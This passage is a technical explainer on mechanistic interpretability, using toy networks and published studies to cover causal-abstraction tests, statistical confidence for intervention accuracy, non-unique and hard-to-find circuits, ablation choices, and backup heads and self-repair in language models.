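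All three kinds of test can catch the mistake about Network B, and ordinary swaps already have. In causal scrubbing, we can start with the input (0,1,1), where Q is 1, and take h2 from (1,1,1), where Q is also 1. But h2 is 0 on (1,1,1), so the output changes from 1 to 0. The local test catches the mistake because no translation can give h2 = 0 a consistent meaning. Each test can catch it only if its inputs include (1,1,1).

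They give different verdicts on other proposals:

| Proposed explanation | Ordinary swaps | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented intermediate steps in a network whose output never changes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A model that only carries the whole input forward | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A description of one of two identical circuits whose results the network averages | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

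The invented steps pass the first two tests because these compare only outputs. A model that carries the whole input forward passes causal scrubbing because its variables have a different value on every input, so there is nothing to swap. The duplicate circuits always agree on ordinary inputs, so one of them is enough to predict the next step. But if we swap only that one, the average changes half as much as the explanation predicts.

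Causal scrubbing also compares average performance before and after the swaps, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. IIA avoids this by counting each wrong output separately. A proposal that passes several of these tests is safer than one that passes only one, but an overseer should also know which inputs and comparisons the researchers used.

### How many swaps are enough?

An IIA measured on a sample of swaps can be too high by luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If a researcher fixes the number *n* of independent swaps in advance, the estimate is within

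√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way. An observed IIA of 98 per cent would then be compatible with both the 100 per cent of Network A and the 96.9 per cent of Network B. Narrowing the margin to one point takes 18,445 swaps.

A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence too. If we draw 50 swaps at random from the 128 for Network B, allowing repeats, there is a 20 per cent chance that none of them fails. We need 95 swaps to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

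The formula is not valid if researchers watch the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often researchers check the results. The simplest version widens the margin for 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps.

Researchers can also test more of the swaps they expect to fail without distorting the estimate. Suppose we suspect that swaps with (1,1,1) as the source often fail. We draw half of our swaps from the usual distribution and half from those with that source. About 14 per cent of the swaps now fail in Network B, instead of 3 per cent. We then weight each result by its usual probability divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme. The weighted average still estimates the original IIA, and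 we have many more failures to examine.

Asiaee applied these methods to simplified models of networks that read handwritten digits and to circuits in the language model GPT-2 Small. The results confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but the data did not support some apparent differences between methods. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one also needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

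The result still depends on the chosen distributions. Swapping one variable in ten is a milder test than swapping half of them, and a high score on one test does not guarantee a high score on the other. If (1,1,1) never occurs as a source, no number of swaps will reveal the error in the wrong model of Network B. The calculation also takes the alignment map as given. With the look-up map for the enlarged Network B, the calculation would confirm a perfect IIA for a model that leaves out the arrow from h1 to h2. A high IIA with a narrow margin justifies a prediction about further swaps drawn from the same distribution and made with the same map.

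## Why is the causal graph hard to recover from the network's structure?

Swaps can test a causal model that somebody has already proposed. An overseer with no model to propose will find it hard to derive one from the computational graph, because the graph's nodes are single units and an explanation needs variables such as "the two shapes match" or "the sum of the first two numbers". The weights don't show which units, or combinations of units, represent such a variable.

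The causal graph is hard to recover because we don't know which variables it should contain, even though we know every connection between the network's units. In ordinary causal discovery, the researcher already has the variables and needs to find the arrows between them. A medical researcher, for example, may have measured smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer in thousands of patients, and want to know which of these affects which. Different graphs can produce the same correlations, but an experiment that changes one variable can often distinguish them. We can easily run almost any experiment on a neural network, but experiments alone don't identify the variables, because we have to choose what to change before we run each one.

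The problem hardly arises in very small networks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the history back to 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train networks. They checked what their networks had learned by inspecting every weight and activation and naming the rule that each neuron encoded. Later researchers cut networks down until they could read them, or wrote programs to extract the rules. Those programs produced too many rules for anyone to follow once the networks passed a certain size.

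Mueller and colleagues treat the computational graph as the full causal graph, but they want a smaller one that keeps only the most important nodes, or whose nodes each mean something to a person. In their example, a language model may refuse a user's request because of an internal variable for toxicity, or merely because the request mentions some demographic group. A model that relies on the toxicity variable is much more likely to behave well on new requests.

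### Which units should be the variables?

The candidate variables in a transformer range from coarse to fine. A researcher can use the output of a whole layer, the output of one attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text), a group of neurons, or a single neuron. A variable can also be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

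A whole layer is easy to test, but its output mixes many things the network represents. Single neurons are also easy to test because each is already part of the network. Groups of neurons are harder because a layer of 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ possible groups. A layer's activation space has infinitely many directions, and finding the useful ones requires an extra tool, such as the rotation that DAS learns or a sparse autoencoder. In the rotated version of Network A, each neuron carried part of both P and Q. Mueller and colleagues report many cases in trained networks where a feature that people can interpret doesn't correspond to any neuron or group of neurons. They also warn that sparse autoencoders are correlational, so a feature found this way still needs an intervention to show that it has a causal effect.

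The choice of units can change the causes of an output. On (1,1,1), x1 = 1 is the only actual cause among Network B's inputs, because we can set x1 to 0 while holding h2 at its actual value of 0. We can also describe the same hidden state by the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h2 − h1. This description loses no information, because we can recover h1 and h2 from s and d. In Network B, h1 and h2 are never both on, so s equals the output on every input. The new graph has arrows from all three inputs to s and from s to y, and d has no effect on y.

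This graph has no h2 to hold fixed. If we set x1 to 0, s stays at 1 and so does the output, whether or not we hold d at its actual value. The actual causes are now {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, the same as for the black box. Both graphs correctly predict the effects of the interventions they can represent. An engineer who can overwrite h2 separately has a good reason to prefer the original graph. But in a trained network with thousands of neurons per layer, it is much less obvious which operations should count as separate.

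Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing units to suit the purpose of the study. They also recommend looking for new kinds of unit, because current work relies mostly on linear ones. The choice of units still needs some limits, since an unrestricted choice can make almost any algorithm fit the network.

### Several circuits can do the same job

Even if everyone agrees on the units, it may be unclear which of them make up the circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and six units:

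- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2. A circuit is faithful if the output is still x2 on all four inputs when we keep the circuit's units and set the others to 0.

Sixteen of the 64 possible sets of units are faithful. Five of these contain no smaller faithful set: {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}. The circuit {v1} copies x2. Each of the other four combines x2 with x1 and then cancels x1 out. Two researchers who found different circuits from these five could disagree about how the network works, even though both circuits would score perfectly on faithfulness.

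Halpern's definition gives a different answer from any of the five circuits. Each of the six units is an actual cause by itself because flipping any one of them flips the output. This includes v6, which is 0 on every input. A faithful circuit can reproduce the output with the rest of the network removed, but it may leave out some of what the output depended on when the full network ran. The five circuits are therefore compatible as long as none is presented as the whole mechanism.

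*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for explaining trained networks. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match it, as DAS does. The paper reports that exhaustive studies of toy networks found several incompatible explanations with both strategies, even when the networks' weights were random.

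Neither strategy removes the ambiguity. A researcher who finds a circuit first still has to interpret it, and the same unit can be interpreted in two ways. The output unit of Network A computes OR if 1 means "true" and AND if 0 means "true", because it is 0 exactly when both hidden units are 0. A researcher who starts from an algorithm can find that it matches several different subspaces of the same network, each with an IIA of 100 per cent.

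Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues trace these problems to a lack of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. We can tell whether a network is A or B by intervening on its hidden units, but not from its outputs alone.

Better experiments help when two explanations fit the same data, but they can't single out one mechanism when the network contains several that are each sufficient for the output. In Network A on (1,1,1), no experiment will show which of the two routes was the real one, because both were real. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues count both situations as sources of non-identifiability, but only the first comes from a lack of evidence. They also concede that identifiability is so far only an analogy, because nobody has yet stated interpretability as a precise problem of statistical inference.

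### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

We could check all 64 sets of units in the toy network, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ sets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether an algorithm could find circuits without checking every set. They study multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that still gives the network's output when all other neurons are set to zero. In the local version of the problem, the circuit must do this for one or a few known inputs. In the global version, it must do so for every possible input.

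| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most *u* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some *k* neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

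(The class #P contains problems that ask for the number of solutions, and its hardest members are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.)

The global question in the first row, whether some circuit agrees with the network on every input, is harder because it combines a search over circuits with a check over all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between the local and global questions partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset so often fail elsewhere. A practical advantage of the local version is that we can translate it into a problem about logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often do well on large cases.

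Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close as we like in proportion to its size. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic guarantee.

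We can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. We remove the neurons in some fixed order, which gives a series of ever smaller circuits from the whole network down to the empty circuit. The whole network gives the right output and we assume the empty circuit doesn't, so somewhere in the series a working circuit is followed by one that fails. Binary search finds such a pair in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neuron removed between the two circuits is essential to the larger one, but the larger circuit's other neurons may be unnecessary.

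Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search programs mostly find circuits of this kind. Their example is ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and co-authors published in 2023. It tries removing one part of the network at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. On the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the output, so ACDC removes only v6, whatever order it tries the units in, and returns five units although one would be enough.

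These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also leave some questions open, including whether it is hard to find a circuit, of any size, from which nothing more can be removed.

### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues try to get stronger guarantees by testing each candidate circuit with a verifier, the kind of program that also proves abductive explanations. They distinguish four degrees of minimality:

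- **Quasi-minimal:** removing some particular unit breaks the circuit. The whole XOR network qualifies.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single unit breaks it, as with {v1, v2, v3}.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of units breaks it, as with {v2, v4}.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit is smaller. Here that is {v1}.

(They give {v1, …, v5} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is locally minimal too.)

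Removing one unit at a time fails on the XOR network because adding units to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding v2 to {v1} does. If the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that a circuit passes whenever a smaller circuit inside it passes, a single pass through the units is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, for the same reason that a single pass through the inputs is enough to find a subset-minimal abductive explanation.

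Hadad and colleagues show how to construct a monotone test. The circuit must match the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. On a set of reference inputs, it must also match the network when the removed units are set to any values they could take on inputs in a region at least as large. Adding a unit back then doesn't make the circuit fail, because it has already passed with every value that unit could have. The proof also requires that values the units take on different inputs can occur together. Network A's hidden units meet this condition, but Network B's don't, because h1 and h2 are each on for some input but never for the same one. The condition seems hard for deep networks to meet in general, because later activations depend on earlier ones.

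To check a circuit, they run it alongside the network and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. In one experiment, they compared circuits found this way with circuits that had only passed a test on sampled inputs. Both kinds had to match the network throughout a small neighbourhood of the inputs. The units were neurons for MNIST's handwritten digits and image filters for the other three datasets.

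| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout (%) | Average size, sampled / proven | Seconds, sampled / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere very close to the tested inputs, even though they had passed their own tests. The proven circuits all held there and were only slightly larger. However, proving them increased the time needed from a fraction of a second to between 3 and 50 minutes. These are small vision networks from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A proof also doesn't make a circuit unique, since all five minimal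 circuits of the XOR network would pass a perfect test.

### The circuit depends on how we remove the rest

To test a circuit, we have to replace the values of the units outside it, which researchers call ablation. They may set these units to zero, to their average over many inputs, or to their values on another input (resampling).

The choice of ablation value already matters in Network B. Suppose we keep h2 and ablate h1 on the input (1,1,1). If we set h1 to 0, h2 turns on and the output is 1, so {h2} passes as a circuit even though h2 was off in the original run. If we instead set h1 to 1/2, its average over the eight inputs, h2 receives 2 − 1/2 = 1.5, which is below its threshold of 2, so the output is 0 and {h2} fails. In Network A, {h2} passes both tests. The two networks therefore have the same circuits on this input under zero ablation but different circuits under mean ablation.

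Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same kind of dependence in language models. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had used the same method. They then retested the best-known circuit in the field, which a 2023 study had identified in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task. The original study reported that the circuit alone recovered 87 per cent of the full network's margin, which is how far its score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one.

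When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the figure rose substantially. With the circuit specified as its discoverers intended, including the positions in the sentence, the median was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. The figure was lower when they ablated by resampling rather than with averages, and also when they ablated at every position in the sentence. It also depended on whether they averaged over prompts before or after converting to a percentage. Figures for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average and still explain an individual output poorly, and an overseer usually has to judge individual outputs.

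Even when a network's workings are known, different ablations can give different answers about which connections it needs. Miller and colleagues tested a tiny transformer whose weights were not trained but translated by a program from a short piece of code. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, carries only information about position. Resampling the connection from another text leaves that information intact, because the third character is third in every text. The connection therefore appears unnecessary under resampling but necessary when it is set to zero, which destroys the information.

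An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth and concluded that three search methods failed to recover it fully. All three methods used or approximated resampling, and when Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. The network and its source code were the same in both comparisons. The zero-ablation circuit covers the whole task, while the resampling circuit covers only the part that varies between inputs. A published circuit is therefore incomplete without a description of the ablation used to define it.

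The circuit that researchers recover also depends on the data they use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A common way to find a circuit is to score each connection by how much the output changes when the connection's value is replaced with its value from another input, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections. In GPT-2 small, where they computed the scores exactly, a connection's score typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With a faster method that estimates the scores from gradients, the variation was often larger than the average.

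They then drew 100 new samples from each dataset and repeated the search on each, using three language tasks and three small language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either, so that 1 means identical circuits. The overlap averaged 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts or generating a fresh dataset had less effect, with averages of about 0.8.

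Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two searches produced different circuits for completing a range of years with a later year. The searches used the same basic estimator but differed in how they averaged the scores and what they substituted for the original values. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and their overlap of 0.086 works out at three shared connections. Yet they were about equally accurate, giving a different answer from the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs.

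On the other two tasks, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of inputs, so their instability is only weak evidence about circuits that work. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that a unique circuit may still exist despite the instability, some of which may come from small samples or crude approximations. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

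### Living with several explanations

One response is to stop looking for a single true circuit. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network and still holds under new conditions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest reporting a distribution over circuits instead of one.

Accepting several explanations suits an engineer with a definite purpose. For example, to be sure that no working circuit is left in the XOR network, the engineer needs a set that includes part of each of the five minimal circuits. The smallest such sets are {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}, and no single circuit is enough to identify them. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that such sets are hard to find. Accepting several explanations also means giving up a unique answer to which mechanism produced an output. That is right for Network A on (1,1,1), which has two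 routes, but wrong for Network B, where only one route was active.

### Choosing by stricter criteria

Another response is to add requirements that rule out some explanations. Requiring simplicity would select {v1} in the XOR network, but the output also depended on the other units. For Network B, the simplest internal model is wrong because it leaves out the arrow from h1 to h2. Preferring small circuits makes explanations easier to read but doesn't make them more accurate.

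Testing explanations on new inputs rules out those that only fit the test data, but it can't separate the five minimal circuits, because they agree on every possible input. We can separate them by testing their predictions about new interventions. Flipping v2 in the full network flips the output, which wouldn't happen if {v1} were the whole mechanism. The other four circuits wrongly predict no change when we flip v1. Only the full set of six units gets every such intervention right, so using this criterion means giving up the brevity that made circuits attractive.

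The method should also not find the same thing in a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified brain regions as responding to the people's emotions. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of places at once, to show what could happen without it.

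Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues produced a similar result with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether its activations indicated which reviews were positive. Several of the main directions in the activations were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Random weights can still pass on information about which words are in the sentence, so the probe found real information in the activations, but not information the network had learned.

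Their remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and to report only results that clearly differ from those on the copies. For probes, they found that this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test "a very low bar", and it would not help with Networks A and B or the XOR network, because each of those computes something definite that more than one account fits.

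### Training the network to match a chosen graph

Interchange intervention training, the method proposed for BERT, gives a network a chosen causal model instead of searching for one in a finished network. Researchers decide in advance which activations *h* will stand for each variable V. They then adjust the network's weights θ to reduce

loss(θ) = Σ CE(f_θ(b; h ← s), g(b; V ← s)),

usually alongside ordinary training on the right answers. This is almost the same loss as in DAS, except that here the place is fixed and the weights change.

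Network B already gives the right output on all eight inputs, so ordinary training wouldn't change it. If we want h2 to stand for Q = x2 AND x3, the extra training can raise the h1-to-h2 weight from −1 to 0, which corrects the four failed swaps and produces Network A. (In practice, the units would have to respond gradually, because gradient descent can't adjust a sharp threshold.) The network's internal graph now matches the model, and the overseer no longer has to decide which units correspond to the model's variables.

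The method doesn't discover the causal model. Tomaszewski (2026) points out in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* that the researcher has to supply it. That is possible for arithmetic or simple logic, but nobody has a complete causal model of how to write an essay or read a scan. The training also changes the network we wanted to explain. An overseer who asks why Network B gave an output on (1,1,1) learns nothing about it from Network A, where x2 and x3 are part of the cause. The trained network has also only learned to pass the swaps used in training, so it still needs testing on other swaps.

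Networks with a known structure are useful for checking methods that try to discover structure. Tomaszewski built an artificial network and hid its structure from a program. The program removed or altered parts, singly and in pairs, and learned to predict the results. Increasing the number of pairs it tried from 4 to 56 reduced its average error on untried interventions from 0.034 to 0.015. The program correctly identified which parts were critical, which duplicated each other and which could be replaced. It did not reliably find parts whose effect depended on their working together, and simpler methods that test one part at a time also identified the critical parts.

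## What counts as the cause when a network has backups inside it?

Engineers often test whether a unit matters by switching it off and checking the output. On the input (1,1,1), this test makes h1 look unimportant in both of our networks, because h2 keeps the output at 1. We can tell the two networks apart by switching h1 off while holding h2 at its actual value.

| Intervention on (1,1,1) | Network A | Network B |
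|---|---|---|
| None | h2 = 1, y = 1 | h2 = 0, y = 1 |
| Set h1 to 0 | h2 = 1, y = 1 | h2 = 1, y = 1 |
| Set h1 to 0 and freeze h2 | h2 = 1, y = 1 | h2 = 0, y = 0 |

Halpern's definition of an actual cause allows this kind of freezing. Philosophers call Network A a case of overdetermination, because two causes operate at once and either alone would be enough. Network B is a case of preemption, in which one cause operates and stops another from taking over.

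Interpretability researchers do something similar in path patching. They replace a unit's value only along chosen connections, while the rest of the network keeps its original values. In Network B, if we send a 0 from h1 to y but still send a 1 from h1 to h2, then h2 stays off and the output falls to 0, just as when we freeze h2. In Network A, the output stays at 1. A researcher using path patching has to pick the path, whereas Halpern's definition is met if any choice of frozen variables works. Someone who patched only the connection from h1 to h2 would switch h2 on, see no change in the output and learn nothing about h1's importance.

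### Backup heads in GPT-2

In 2023, Kevin Wang and co-authors found backups in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads can do much of the same work when those three are missing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate. The intact model scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowers the margin only to 2.29, a loss of 11 per cent, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Then freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowers the margin by a further 0.57. This is the test we used on Network B, and it shows that the backups' response was maintaining the output. But the backups already contributed something in the intact model, so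 GPT-2 resembles a mixture of Networks A and B.

Backups are hard to find because a completely dormant one can look the same as an irrelevant head in every measurement of the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. This ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

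In a wider test on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't distinguish our two networks on (1,1,1), because in both of them h2 starts to matter once h1 is gone.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) named a similar kind of compensation, observed between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. A toy model in the paper shows two ways a component can have no overall effect. The model's output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is the contribution of later components. If f = −x, f cancels x and y is always 0. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when someone sets x to 0, f replaces the lost contribution and y remains u. In both cases, setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

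### Backups and brakes

An output can survive the loss of a component because other components contribute more, or because components that were working against the output stop doing so. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects on the indirect-object task. Some attention heads retrieve the right name. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress when the retrieval heads are missing.

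Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL caused the rest of the network to restore 0.97 points of the margin. Increased contributions from other components accounted for 0.51 points, and weaker suppression for 0.32. The rest came from the final rescaling of activations before the output.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six sizes of the Pythia language model. When they removed retrieval heads that contributed 0.5 points, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 points of the loss reached the output. In another experiment, they removed contributions of about 0.8 points and froze the components that would normally respond. A negative loss in the table means the margin rose.

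| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing shows that the retrieval heads in the three smallest models help, though simple ablation alone would make them look useless. In the largest model, freezing adds 0.30 to the loss, even though the other heads' contributions had risen by only 0.07 overall. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the backup response there is spread over many heads whose changes partly cancel, but they have not tested this. The losses also include any effect of freezing on later computation, which may be why the loss in the 2.8B model is twice the contribution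 removed. The figures therefore don't measure each component's exact share.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on at all. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons through a range of settings λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit r contributed to the right answer, and found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

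E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between. A unit that stayed inactive until the signal was lost and then switched on would not produce a straight line.

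This is good evidence that the connection behind the repair exists all the time, at least on this one task. It doesn't show that every such unit was working against the answer beforehand, because a unit can have a negative slope and still contribute positively in the intact model, as GPT-2's backups do. Network B fits both descriptions, since the weight of −1 from h1 to h2 is always there but h2 comes on only when h1 goes off. An overseer who wants to know what caused a particular output can freeze the responding unit whether it responds linearly or like a switch.

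Opposition between components is also common when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output. This looks like a backup taking over, but they warn that the effect may have a separate cause. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern of opposition, so that pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

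Training may encourage redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that gradient descent on hierarchically structured data tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that some can compensate for others. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), further training on the indirect-object task steadily increased how much the network compensated for the loss of one name mover, up to a point where the behaviour changed abruptly.

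But not every circuit has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy and searched for another in what was left. In all four models, the new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The search could still have missed a backup spread over a much larger part of the network. None of these experiments tested the largest current models, so we don't know how much self-repair those have.

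### Mueller's argument

Aaron Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) that methods which change one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either can push a third neuron, which predicts country names, close to its maximum. Removing only one of the first two hardly affects the third, so such a method may find neither. Mueller adds that this could bias what researchers learn about networks, since some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others.

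Mueller says that in cases of preemption, simple ablation would find the main cause but miss the backup. This is right when the backup compensates for only part of the loss from ablating the main cause, as in GPT-2. In Network B on (1,1,1), the backup compensates for all of the loss, and ablation finds neither cause.

The "ambiguous effects" in the title arise because dependence isn't always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Under Halpern's definition, too, the boulder is not a cause of the survival, whether or not we hold the ducking fixed. So two arrows in a circuit, from A to B and from B to the output, don't show that A affects the output.

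An explanation should also include some components that don't affect the output. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature that detects succession, but nothing in the circuit led to it. Mueller searched for what changes that feature instead of what changes the output. He found a chain of features, first for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the texts he used. He therefore recommends keeping some of these local causes and testing on more varied data.

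Mueller admits that, when he wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in neural networks usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference.

### Switching components on as well as off

Testing every combination of components would find all redundant causes but would take far too long. Mueller suggests searching through combinations step by step and switching components on as well as off. On the input (0,0,0), switching on either h1 or h2 turns on the output in both of our networks, so this test finds both units.

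*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops the second suggestion. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), switching them off one at a time can miss them, but switching them on one at a time finds both. If both are needed (an AND gate), the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two tests. In GPT-2 small, they added the combination to three existing search methods and compared the resulting circuits with standard circuits of the same size on three tasks. Removing the new circuits did more damage, and searches with different random seeds gave more consistent results. The new circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output, so Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to show directly that the new circuits are better.

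In the indirect-object circuit, nearly all the connections into an OR gate came from components with the same function, as we would expect of backups. This is some evidence for the redundancy Mueller was looking for. But h1 and h2 feed an OR gate in both Network A and Network B, so we can't infer from the gate alone whether both inputs were active. We still have to check their actual values and freeze one while changing the other.

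### Do actual causes survive abstraction?

We can freeze a variable only if the causal model includes it. That is why the black-box model of Network B gives {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} as the causes on (1,1,1), while the full graph gives only {x1}. Causal abstraction guarantees only that matching interventions have matching effects, and no intervention on the black box matches freezing h2 at 0.

Any set of inputs that is a cause in the black box still contains a cause in the full network. If changing x1 and x2 turns the output off in the black box, it also does so in the full network, because changing the inputs has the same effect on the output in both models. But the set may no longer be minimal, because the full network's extra variables can let a smaller set pass the test. An overseer who has only the black box can conclude that {x1, x2} contains a cause, but not that x2 is part of that cause.

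An output can also have a cause in the full graph but none in the black box. For example, a network might have one input z, two hidden units a = z and b = NOT z, and the output a OR b. The output is always 1, so it has no cause in the black box. In the full graph with z = 1, we can set z to 0 while holding b at its actual value of 0, and the output becomes 0. Halpern's definition therefore makes z = 1 an actual cause of an output that no input could have changed. This is defensible if we want to know which route was active, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs to change.

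Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, examines how adding variables to a model changes what counts as a cause. He shows that in five examples critics had used against his and Pearl's definition, the critics' model fits two different stories with different intuitive causes. In four of the examples, he separates the stories by adding variables that describe the mechanism. Networks A and B are a similar pair because they share a black-box model but have different mechanisms.

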